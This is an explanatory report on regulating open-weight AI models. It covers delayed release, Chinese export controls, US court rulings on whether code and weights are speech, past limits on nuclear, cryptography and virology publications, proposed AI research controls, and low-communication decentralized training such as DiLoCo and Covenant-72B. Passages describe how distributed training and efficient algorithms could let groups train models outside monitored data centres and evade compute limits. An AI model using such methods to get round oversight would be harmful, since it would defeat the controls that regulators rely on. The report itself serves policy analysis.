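The delay would be most useful against hacking. A few months would do little against biological weapons if defences take years, so a model with dangerous biological capabilities would need a longer delay or a refusal to allow its release. The rule would also need a way to end the delay, or a cautious regulator could extend it indefinitely and turn staged release into a ban.

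### China's control over its own weights

No American rule can require Moonshot to delay an upload from Beijing, but the Chinese government could. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai have published strong models under current Chinese law. In October, China proposed export controls that might stop this for models with more than two trillion parameters, if posting weights counts as exporting them. K3 would have about 3.1 trillion parameters if its file used four bits for each, or 1.6 trillion at eight bits, so its successors could easily pass the threshold even if K3 does not.

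Such a rule would weaken one of the main arguments against American restrictions, that they would drive users to Chinese models. If Beijing kept its best weights at home, users would have fewer good Chinese models to turn to. Existing copies of K3 would remain, but they would fall further behind newer models each year.

If China licensed model exports, it could also require safety tests before granting a license. Anthropic accepts in its post that testing has to be global to be effective, and Amodei thinks China might cooperate against AI-assisted biological weapons because an attack would endanger it too. However, export controls normally protect a country's technology, so officials might approve a dangerous model that served China's interests and block a harmless one that rivals could copy.

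Since the proposal does not cover online services, Moonshot could stop publishing weights and sell online access instead. The United States could restrict that service far more easily than a downloaded file, by targeting payments, apps and network connections. But American users who had kept their data private by running Chinese models on their own machines would have to send it to a Chinese company, keep using an old model or find another supplier.

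## Court rulings on published code and whether releasing weights is protected speech

A publisher challenging an export licence for weights, a mandatory test before release or a ban on K3 in an American court would argue that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects its right to post the file. No court appears to have ruled on whether releasing weights is protected speech. Vagle still called the question unclear in late October 2026, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that the Supreme Court has never decided whether even ordinary software is speech. The closest rulings come from lower courts and concern encryption programs, a tool for copying DVDs and files for 3D-printing guns.

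### How courts review limits on speech

The First Amendment covers speech and also conduct that conveys a message, such as burning a flag. A law that restricts neither needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and courts almost always uphold it.

If a law does restrict speech, how strictly courts review it depends largely on whether it is content-based. In Mark and Scher's example, a ban on showing cannabis in public service announcements is content-based, while a ban on broadcasting any such announcements after 10 p.m. is content-neutral. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most content-based laws, so the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) write in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that such laws rarely survive.

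Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny. The government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must not restrict much more speech than necessary. Courts use a similar test for laws that regulate conduct but also happen to limit expression. For example, a ban on outdoor fires meant to prevent wildfires also stops protesters from burning effigies.

Courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, which stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to justify a prior restraint. A licensing system is also a prior restraint, but courts may accept one with adequate procedural safeguards.

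### Encryption programs

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, and the State Department refused him permission to publish his paper on Snuffle or its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. He sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that code does not lose its protection as speech just because a computer can run it. They also objected that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions, and provided no court review.

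The opinion never became binding. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before they could decide. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) points out that other courts still cite the opinion's reasoning.

The *Bernstein* majority expressly confined its ruling to source code and took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Rozenshtein reads the ruling correctly on this point, while Mark and Scher wrongly say that the court denied object code protection. The trial judge had gone further than the majority and held that object code is speech because it still contains the text of the source program. That reasoning is hard to apply to weights, because nobody wrote an earlier, readable version of them.

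Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Commerce Department required a licence for the electronic files, although he could print the same code in a book without one. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code as an "expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". But it did not strike down the licensing rules, which the government had since relaxed. It said courts should consider what a program can do when they weigh the government's interest, and it sent the case back for a decision under the new rules. The holding on source code still binds federal trial courts in the Sixth Circuit.

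*Junger* helps open-weight publishers somewhat, since researchers exchange weights to study how models work. But the legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom Rozenshtein quotes, objected that this reasoning would protect everything. Handing someone a padlock is the best way to show them how it works, yet nobody thinks selling padlocks is speech. A publisher therefore needs to show that the weights communicate something besides how they work.

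### DVD copying

In 1999 Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted DeCSS, a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids distributing such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit in New York agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order forbidding him to post it or knowingly link to copies elsewhere. The judges found that the statute targeted what the program does when someone runs it rather than the ideas it conveys, so they applied intermediate scrutiny, which the order survived. Corley did not appeal to the Supreme Court, and the ruling stands. Mark and Scher cite a 2022 decision in Washington that took a similar view of the same statute.

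*Corley* is the most useful precedent for a government that wants to restrict weights. The government could concede that weights are speech and still win by arguing that it objects to what the model can do. However, DeCSS unlocks a disc without teaching the user anything, whereas a language model usually helps an attacker by giving them information. A court might therefore find it harder to separate what a language model does from what it communicates.

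A year before *Corley*, the same court refused to treat a trading program as speech in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000). The program generated instructions to buy and sell currency futures, and its sellers advertised that customers should follow them without thinking. Weights resemble that program in that a computer carries out the calculations without anyone reading the numbers, but people do read and think about the model's answers.

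### Gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files in 2013 for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. The State Department had the company take them down under arms export rules, and the company sued two years later. A federal judge denied the company an injunction to stop the department from enforcing the rules, and the Fifth Circuit upheld that denial in 2016 because of the risk to national security. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech, although a dissenting judge thought they were. Rozenshtein mistakenly says that the majority upheld an injunction against distributing the files.

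The State Department settled in 2018, and several states sued to block the settlement. A 2020 rule moved control over the files to the Commerce Department, but a court order delayed the transfer until 2021. Meanwhile, New Jersey made it a crime to give code for printing a firearm to anyone except a licensed gun manufacturer, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). Defense Distributed challenged that law too.

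On 12 February 2026 three judges of the Third Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's case. Writing for the court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) said the dispute "treads fresh ground" on the protection of computer code. She accepted that code can be speech but excluded "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use", in a passage quoted in Mr. Colion Noir's *Third Circuit*, an article on a gun-rights website. A plaintiff must therefore allege facts showing that its own code is expressive, and Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that Defense Distributed had not alleged enough.

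A better complaint might succeed, so Everytown Law, which litigates for gun control, goes too far when it describes the decision as finding no constitutional barrier to regulating these files. In a later Florida lawsuit, a designer whom California had sued over similar files described them as digital sculptures full of political satire, including a design that mocks the governor of Pennsylvania. According to AmmoLand's *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026), he and his fellow plaintiffs also say that the files cannot drive a printer until a user has processed them with other software and made several choices.

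Under the Third Circuit's test, a publisher that posted weights with only a licence and some benchmark scores might also have its case dismissed. Its case would be stronger if it explained how it chose the training data to give the model a particular outlook, or showed that it released the weights as a protest against regulation.

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". In September, the Court directed New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026). Such an order usually means that at least one justice wants to hear the other side, not that the Court will take the case. The petition also raises a dispute about which court should have heard the lawsuit, so the justices could take the case and resolve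 it without discussing code.

### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein argues that there is no general right to distribute weights, because they mainly instruct machines and nobody uses them to communicate. He compares a few lines of Python, which anyone who knows a little of the language can follow, with the weights of the small model they create, which even an expert cannot interpret. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also classifies sharing weights as conduct. This view fits the rulings on source code, which relied on the fact that programmers read it, and fits the Third Circuit's exclusion of functional code even better.

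Rozenshtein allows an exception for users. A government could not ban the sale of a video game just because nobody reads the file on the disc, and a restriction on weights might similarly interfere with people's right to use a model. He thinks this seldom matters because most people use models through online services, but it matters to someone who runs an open-weight model to keep private writing off a company's servers. The Supreme Court has also protected tools of expression that are not themselves speech. In 1983 it struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. A ban on every open-weight writing assistant would raise a similar problem, but a rule limited to models that help make biological weapons would leave users with plenty of other models.

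Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view. He regards a language model's weights as data that encode an enormous collection of speech. People decide what goes into that collection, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a curated compilation of other people's speech as expressive. Paradis doesn't think it matters that weights are unreadable, since a digital photograph is also unreadable until a computer decodes it.

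Paradis's best argument is the one from curation, which a publisher could plead in the Third Circuit. The comparison with a photograph is weaker because decoding an image file returns the picture the sender chose, whereas a model can produce answers that its developer never saw and would reject. Paradis replies that existing doctrine does not require speech to convey a discrete idea, which is why it protects instrumental music.

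Even if he is right that weights are speech, it does not follow that a limit on a model's size would need to survive strict scrutiny, as he says it and a rule on image resolution would. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to New York's control of concert volume in Central Park, although the First Amendment fully protects music. In *Corley*, the judges likewise applied intermediate scrutiny to a program they had accepted as speech. A compute threshold is more like a volume limit than a law against models that criticise the president, which would certainly deserve strict scrutiny.

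Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, but not its weights, because engineers write algorithms as readable text and teach and discuss them. Paradis concludes nearly the opposite because he treats algorithms mostly as instructions, which courts protect less than data. The rulings in *Bernstein* and *Junger* support Mark and Scher on algorithms, but no appeals court has fully tested the analogy with object code on which they base their view of weights. If Mark and Scher are right, a state could restrict the release of a trained model more easily than the publication of a method for training one cheaply.

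### A licence for models that fail a biological-risk test

Suppose Congress requires developers of large models to have them tested before publishing the weights. An approved laboratory fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals, then asks volunteers with no training in biology to plan the production of a known pathogen. Half of them get the model and the other half get only a search engine. If the share of workable plans is at least 20 percentage points higher with the model, the developer needs a licence to publish. In one test, 45 per cent of the volunteers with the model produce workable plans, compared with 15 per cent of the others, so the developer needs a licence. The licensing agency refuses to grant one, and the developer sues.

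Congress would have to write this law itself. Mark and Scher explain that under the major questions doctrine, courts do not let an agency claim a power this important without clear authority from Congress. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court decisions has left only a narrow path for federal rules on open weights.

If the developer does not allege that its weights express anything, a court that follows the Third Circuit will find no speech to protect. The government will then win easily, because it needs only a rational link between the licence and public safety.

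If the developer does plead an expressive purpose, the government will cite *Corley* and ask for intermediate scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is clearly an important interest, and the rule treats models of every political outlook alike. The developer can still publish its paper and training code, sell filtered access to the model, or release a version without the dangerous knowledge. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein defend SB 1047 on similar grounds in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, arguing that a state may block a release even when no known safeguard would let the model pass.

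The government's evidence would be easier to challenge than its purpose. In a 1994 case on cable television, the Supreme Court said the government must show that the harms are real and that the restriction materially reduces them. A workable plan does not prove that a novice could complete the laboratory work. Refusing this licence will also barely reduce the risk if a comparable model can already be downloaded, so the government's case is strongest against the first model with a dangerous ability.

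The developer would argue for strict scrutiny because examiners judge the model by its answers on one subject. Mark and Scher see a real chance that a court would agree. The government could reply that the answers are only evidence of what the model can do. Even so, the harm would still come from information the model gives to a person.

A licence requirement could survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, without proof that the groups in the case were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that a future risk can justify a restriction. But *Holder* concerned help given directly to named groups, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently in those groups' favour. A publisher that posts weights for everyone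 is not directing help to a particular group. *Holder* therefore gives stronger support to the government's claim that its interest is compelling than to its claim that the licence is narrowly tailored.

To argue that the law isn't narrow enough, the developer would propose alternatives, such as a delayed release or stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The government could answer that a delay doesn't help if vaccines take years, and that screening misses suppliers who refuse to take part. The government might win with a 20-point threshold and strong evidence, but a law with a five-point threshold could cover an ordinary biology tutor and would probably fail.

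Because the developer needs permission in advance, the law is also a prior restraint if weights are speech. Mark and Scher list four safeguards for licensing schemes, which come largely from rulings on film censorship and public permits:

- Clear standards. The tasks and the 20-point threshold limit the agency's discretion. A power to refuse any model that seems "contrary to national security" would not.
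- A prompt decision. The law could give the agency 30 days from the test result and forbid publication during that time. An agency that could wait indefinitely would have a power to ban by silence.
- Judicial review. The developer must be able to get a quick ruling, since a model that waits two years for a judge will be obsolete.
- The burden of proof. The agency must justify its refusal. If each group had 50 volunteers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 13 to 47 points, so the agency could not confidently say that the model had reached 20. With 200 in each group, the interval would run from about 21.5 to 38.5.

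Mark and Scher cite *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) to say that a content-neutral scheme can do without these safeguards, but that overstates the ruling. The Supreme Court relaxed the procedural rules for park permits but still required adequate standards and effective review by a court.

Vagle's advice to put speech safeguards in any licensing regime is sound, and Mark and Scher likewise tell legislators to assume strong protection. If a court later decides that weights are not speech, the safeguards will only have created some unnecessary paperwork for the agency. But without them, a court that decides weights are speech may strike down the whole scheme, and developers could publish dangerous weights before Congress writes another. The safeguards could still cause harm if a missed deadline meant automatic approval, since nobody can recall published weights. A better law would send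 a case the agency hasn't decided in time straight to a judge and keep the weights private for a short, fixed period.

The June 2026 order to Anthropic had few of these protections. *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), published in the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called it a prior restraint or licensing system. BIS would have a similar problem if it narrowed the publication exclusion and began licensing weights by private letter. Congress has exempted BIS's export decisions from the usual form of judicial review, and the *Bernstein* majority objected to much the same combination of wide discretion and weak review.

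Congress could also drop the licence and require publishers only to post their test results. This would compel speech instead of restricting it, which raises a separate First Amendment question. xAI has challenged a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that a federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law but thought xAI might still win. They expect courts to accept laws that require facts more readily than laws that require contested judgments. On that view, a duty to publish a test score is more likely to survive a court challenge than a duty to give an opinion on catastrophic risk.

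### Foreign weights and foreign law

Moonshot, as a foreign company operating abroad, has no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to download K3 may. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A ban on Chinese weights because of their political views would probably fail for the same reason. A ban based on security might survive, since in January 2025 the Court upheld the law against TikTok under intermediate scrutiny, relying on the risk that China would collect Americans' data. That reasoning would apply to Moonshot's own chatbot but not to K3's weights, because running them on a private machine sends no data to China.

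European and Chinese courts would not follow these steps. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression, research and business, and judges ask whether a restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it. A publisher fighting a recall under the AI Act could therefore make a serious argument without first proving that weights are speech. China's constitution also mentions free speech, but its courts do not strike down statutes for violating it, so a publisher there has little legal basis for challenging even a complete ban on releasing weights. Paradis notes that Chinese rules require AI systems to follow "socialist core values" and that officials check training data and answers for compliance. Such a rule would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States.

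## Limits on publishing research in nuclear physics, cryptography, virology and AI

Under the hypothetical licensing law, a developer that had to keep its weights private could still publish its paper and training code. Allowing this makes the law easier to defend in court, but a paper on cheaper training can help many others build a similar model.

### How a paper can weaken a compute threshold

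If researchers publish a training method that needs a tenth as many operations, a run of 10^24 FLOP can produce a model as capable as one that previously took 10^25 FLOP, but the smaller run falls below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. At $2 per processor-hour and 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed, the compute cost drops from about $14 million to $1.4 million, which many universities could raise.

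Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To keep covering the same capability after t years, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to:

10^25 / 3^t

At that rate, a tenfold gain takes a little over two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2 on its own. But some methods help more in large training runs than in small ones, so a university might not get the full benefit of a discovery made at a large company.

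Compute rules also miss most of the research behind these gains. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. That much compute costs about $1,400 at the price above. To slow such work, a state would have to restrict the research or its publication, as governments have tried to do in other fields.

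### Nuclear weapons and the "born secret" rule

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before the American government required it. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others withheld several papers, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists rejected graphite after a faulty measurement and relied on heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Mark and Scher quote a history of classification suggesting that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

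Congress made nuclear secrecy compulsory in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The current version covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, as well as some data on nuclear materials and energy, unless the government has released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies as soon as someone has the idea, even if they work privately and have never seen a classified document. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission persuaded *Scientific American* to alter an article by the physicist Hans Bethe and burn 3,000 printed copies.

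The main court test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with a degree in economics, had spent six months working out the design of a hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews with government employees. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, sent his article to the Department of Energy for comment, and the department sued to stop publication. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) first issued a temporary order against disclosing any restricted data in the article and then an injunction. The government had argued only that publication would make other countries more likely to get the bomb, or to get it sooner. Warren thought this was enough because wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war.

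The injunction lasted six months, and the information became public in the meantime. A researcher found detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had released them by mistake. The government's court filings indicated that Morland's design was largely correct. In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by Chuck Hansen, a programmer who had deduced much of the same information as a hobby. The government abandoned its case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1979) dismissed it on 1 October, and the magazine published the article in November.

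Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Judge Warren's opinion still provides precedent for classification disputes. But the opinion has limited weight because it was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and no higher court decided whether he was right. Prosecutors have rarely tested the law in court since, partly because a trial can expose more of the information they want to protect.

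Nobody has shown that Morland's article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. A builder also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are much harder to obtain than published information. Control of these materials probably did more than secrecy to keep nuclear weapons from private groups.

### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had no born-secret law for cryptography. In 1977 one of its employees warned a professional society of engineers that publishing new encryption methods might violate arms export rules. Academics presented their work anyway. The government could also use the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets it forbid an inventor to disclose a patent application. In 1978 it imposed such an order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee. After protests,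 it lifted the order within about two months.

The NSA then sought an agreement with researchers. A study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended in 1981 that authors send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

Public funding gave the government some influence, but less than the NSA wanted. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, that the NSA would pay for part of his research. He objected because he feared the NSA would control his results, and the foundation eventually funded him itself.

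The voluntary system could not stop a paper from spreading once copies were circulating. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish new encryption designs by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed, but a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. In the 1990s the government relied instead on compulsory export licences, which led to the lawsuits by Bernstein and Junger.

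Secrecy lasted longer when the people who knew the secret worked for cooperative employers. IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique, in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request, but two Israeli academics discovered it independently and published it in 1990. British intelligence invented a method equivalent to RSA in 1973 and hid it until 1997, but outsiders had reinvented it by 1977. Secrecy gave the two governments leads of about 16 years and four years, respectively.

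### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other in Wisconsin. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both. That December a government advisory board, which had no power to block publication, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

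The journals held the papers while officials tried and failed to find a workable way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. Flu researchers in many countries wanted to know the mutations so they could watch for them in wild birds, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full that spring and summer.

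The Dutch government had a stronger legal tool in export controls. It required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his manuscript to *Science*, arguing that the paper contained controlled technology. He applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

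American policy then concentrated on earlier stages of research. In 2012 the government ordered its agencies to review work they funded on dangerous pathogens, and from 2014 to 2017 it paused funding for some experiments that could make flu and related viruses more dangerous. Funders are better placed than journals to control such research because they can change an experiment before it produces a result that would have to be hidden, but their rules don't bind a laboratory that pays for its own work.

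### How AI research compares

Few people could do the relevant work in any of these fields, but that alone did not keep it secret. The academic cryptographers of 1977 were a small group, but they wanted to publish. Szilard's colleagues agreed to withhold their results because they feared a German bomb.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier development. A government could keep track of that many people. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and small experiments are cheap enough for many of them to make useful discoveries.

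Funding gives governments less influence over AI than over virology. Companies pay for most frontier research, so grant conditions would mainly affect universities. Many closed developers already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, while DeepSeek and other open-weight publishers describe theirs in detailed reports. A publication limit would therefore affect open developers and academics more than closed companies.

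AI chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium, but they are a weaker safeguard. AI research may reduce the number of chips a model needs by roughly two-thirds every year, while publishing a bomb design does not reduce the plutonium a bomb needs at that rate.

### Two proposals for restricting AI research

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty caps the size of training runs, and its Articles VIII and IX restrict research that could make the cap ineffective. The restrictions cover:

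- training methods that would greatly increase general capabilities or reduce the compute they require;
- distributed or decentralized methods that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that help them evade the compute limits;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

An international Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would classify this research as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. Member states would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The division could change the definitions as the field developed. Each country would set its own penalties and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries.

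Mark and Scher examine a domestic scheme modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. Congress would authorise an agency to classify dangerous AI research, including private and academic work, and to release it once it was safe. Anyone who published classified findings would face consequences similar to those for leaking other secrets. A new rule could take 240 days even with a 60-day comment period, because the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review the draft and another 90 for the final version. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, it would halve in that time. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt the agency from some of these procedures, though faster rules would give researchers less chance to object.

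### Academic freedom and safety research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They would permit work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, if it did not advance general capabilities. That exception would protect a hospital testing a model on X-rays, but it would not clearly protect a computer scientist whose better method for training on medical records also improved general-purpose models.

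Scher suggests that researchers register their plans so they learn early whether a project is allowed, although he accepts that the effects of research are hard to predict. He also proposes review before publication, with automated classifiers to speed it up. The H5N1 board took months over two papers, so human reviewers could not give the same attention to thousands of AI papers a year. A classifier could screen them all, but it might wrongly block harmless work or approve a dangerous method. Scher warns that governments could also use these powers for political repression.

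In the United States, a ban on publishing a paper would have to meet the strict test from the Pentagon Papers case. Mark and Scher think this would require hard evidence of the danger. A paper that makes training 20 per cent cheaper would almost never meet that standard on its own, even if ten such papers together cut the cost of training to about a ninth. Warren accepted an indirect danger in 1979, but the destructive power of the hydrogen bomb was not in doubt.

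Restrictions could also impede safety research. Training from human feedback, developed partly to make AI follow people's wishes, also made chatbots much more useful. Article VIII does not list safety research among the work it encourages, but it restricts only safety research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification. The controlled category could let safety researchers continue under supervision, but they would need a quick way to appeal when an official misjudged a project. Scher and colleagues answer that a halt gives safety researchers more time. This is persuasive if researchers can learn enough from existing models, but less so if the important problems appear only in more capable ones.

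### Enforcement at home and abroad

An American classification law would not stop a laboratory in Beijing or Paris from publishing the same method, and American developers could then read it. The law would delay the spread of a discovery only while American researchers were ahead. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt must extend to all countries. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Their treaty would start with the United States and China and pressure other countries to join.

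Even a worldwide ban would be hard to verify. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including interviews, rewards for whistleblowers, auditors inside companies and automated review of code. One of the more promising is to inspect large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might discover an efficient algorithm on a few processors, but it would risk exposure by using it in a monitored data centre. Inspections would fail if the algorithm were efficient enough to train a dangerous model on unmonitored hardware.

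Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold efficiency gain would take at least 21 years instead of two. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because a state with a secret programme might employ some of the best researchers, and AI systems could increasingly do the work themselves. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem because a group with capable AI researchers would need only compute.

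## Covenant-72B and training over the open internet

A group with an efficient algorithm but no data centre could train a model by pooling other people's computers. The company Covenant AI organised such a run for Covenant-72B, a language model with 72.7 billion parameters. Anyone with a powerful enough server could join without approval, and contributors exchanged their results over ordinary internet connections. The run depended on a training method that needs far less communication than usual.

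### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, thousands of processors work on different parts of the same batch of text. Each calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how every weight should change to improve the model's predictions. The processors average their gradients, update the weights and move on to the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they exchange updates several times a second.

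For a model as large as Covenant-72B, with two bytes for each number, one gradient takes up:

(72.7 × 10^9) × 2 bytes ≈ 145 GB

At an upload speed of 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) per second, sending that gradient once would take over three hours, and training requires many thousands of updates. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over a typical home connection would take about 5,000 years.

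### Training separately and averaging the results

Low-communication training lets each site work alone for a while. The best-known version is DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind:

1. Every site starts with the same model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and sends the difference.
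4. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site continues from the updated model.

If θ stands for the shared weights, θ_i for the weights at site i after its H steps, and k for the number of sites, the update is:

D = [(θ_old − θ_1) + … + (θ_old − θ_k)] / k

m_new = β × m_old + D

θ_new = θ_old − α × (D + β × m_new)

Here α sets the size of the update, m is momentum, a running total of earlier changes that keeps the model moving in a consistent direction, and β sets how much of the old total carries over. With α = 1 and β = 0, the new model is the average of the sites' models. For example, if a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94, the average difference is 0.08 and the new weight is 0.92.

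Douillard and colleagues tested this at eight sites with H = 500, so the sites communicated 500 times less often than in ordinary training. Their 150-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means better predictions), compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of data and compute. Their largest model had 400 million parameters, less than one per cent of Covenant-72B's size.

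They also found that adding sites generally improved the model, but each new site also added data and compute. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) kept the total data fixed in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* and found that going from 8 sites to 32 raised DiLoCo's loss, another measure of prediction error, from 2.81 to 2.93. Ordinary training had a loss of 2.69. Epoch AI estimates that moving from one site to eight lowers performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a data centre to produce an equally good model, though nobody has tested it at that scale.

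### Compression and streaming

DiLoCo lets sites communicate rarely, but each update is as large as the model. Sarfi and colleagues developed SparseLoCo, the method used to train Covenant-72B, to shrink these updates by sending only the largest changes. SparseLoCo divides most of the weights into blocks of 4,096. In the Covenant run, it sent the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits to round each change to one of four values and another 12 bits to record its position. Each site saves the changes it did not send and adds most of them to its next update, so small changes in the same direction add up until they are large enough to send. This store of unsent changes also serves much of the same purpose as DiLoCo's momentum.

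Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report that this compresses updates more than 146 times. That ratio assumes an uncompressed update with 32 bits per weight:

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

The 145 GB update above uses two bytes (16 bits) per value, so its compression ratio is 73 rather than 146. The compressed update is about 2 GB and takes roughly 160 seconds to upload at 100 megabits per second.

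Streaming further reduces the time processors spend waiting. Epoch AI explains that sites can exchange one part of the model while they continue training, then move on to the next part. This spreads the data transfer more evenly over time but doesn't necessarily reduce the total. In tests, streaming combined with DiLoCo and 4-bit rounding reduced the bandwidth requirement about a hundredfold.

These methods also help companies that own several data centres. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a version called Decoupled DiLoCo that can use spare processors in different places and combine different generations of Google's chips in one training run. This is distributed but not decentralized training, since Google owns all the hardware.

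### Who could join the Covenant run

Each contributor needed a server with at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, the generation after the H100, so an ordinary home computer could not take part. At least 70 accounts contributed in total, but an average of only 16.9 contributed to each update. Lidin and colleagues capped the number per update at 20 and kept a few extra contributors active to replace any that dropped out.

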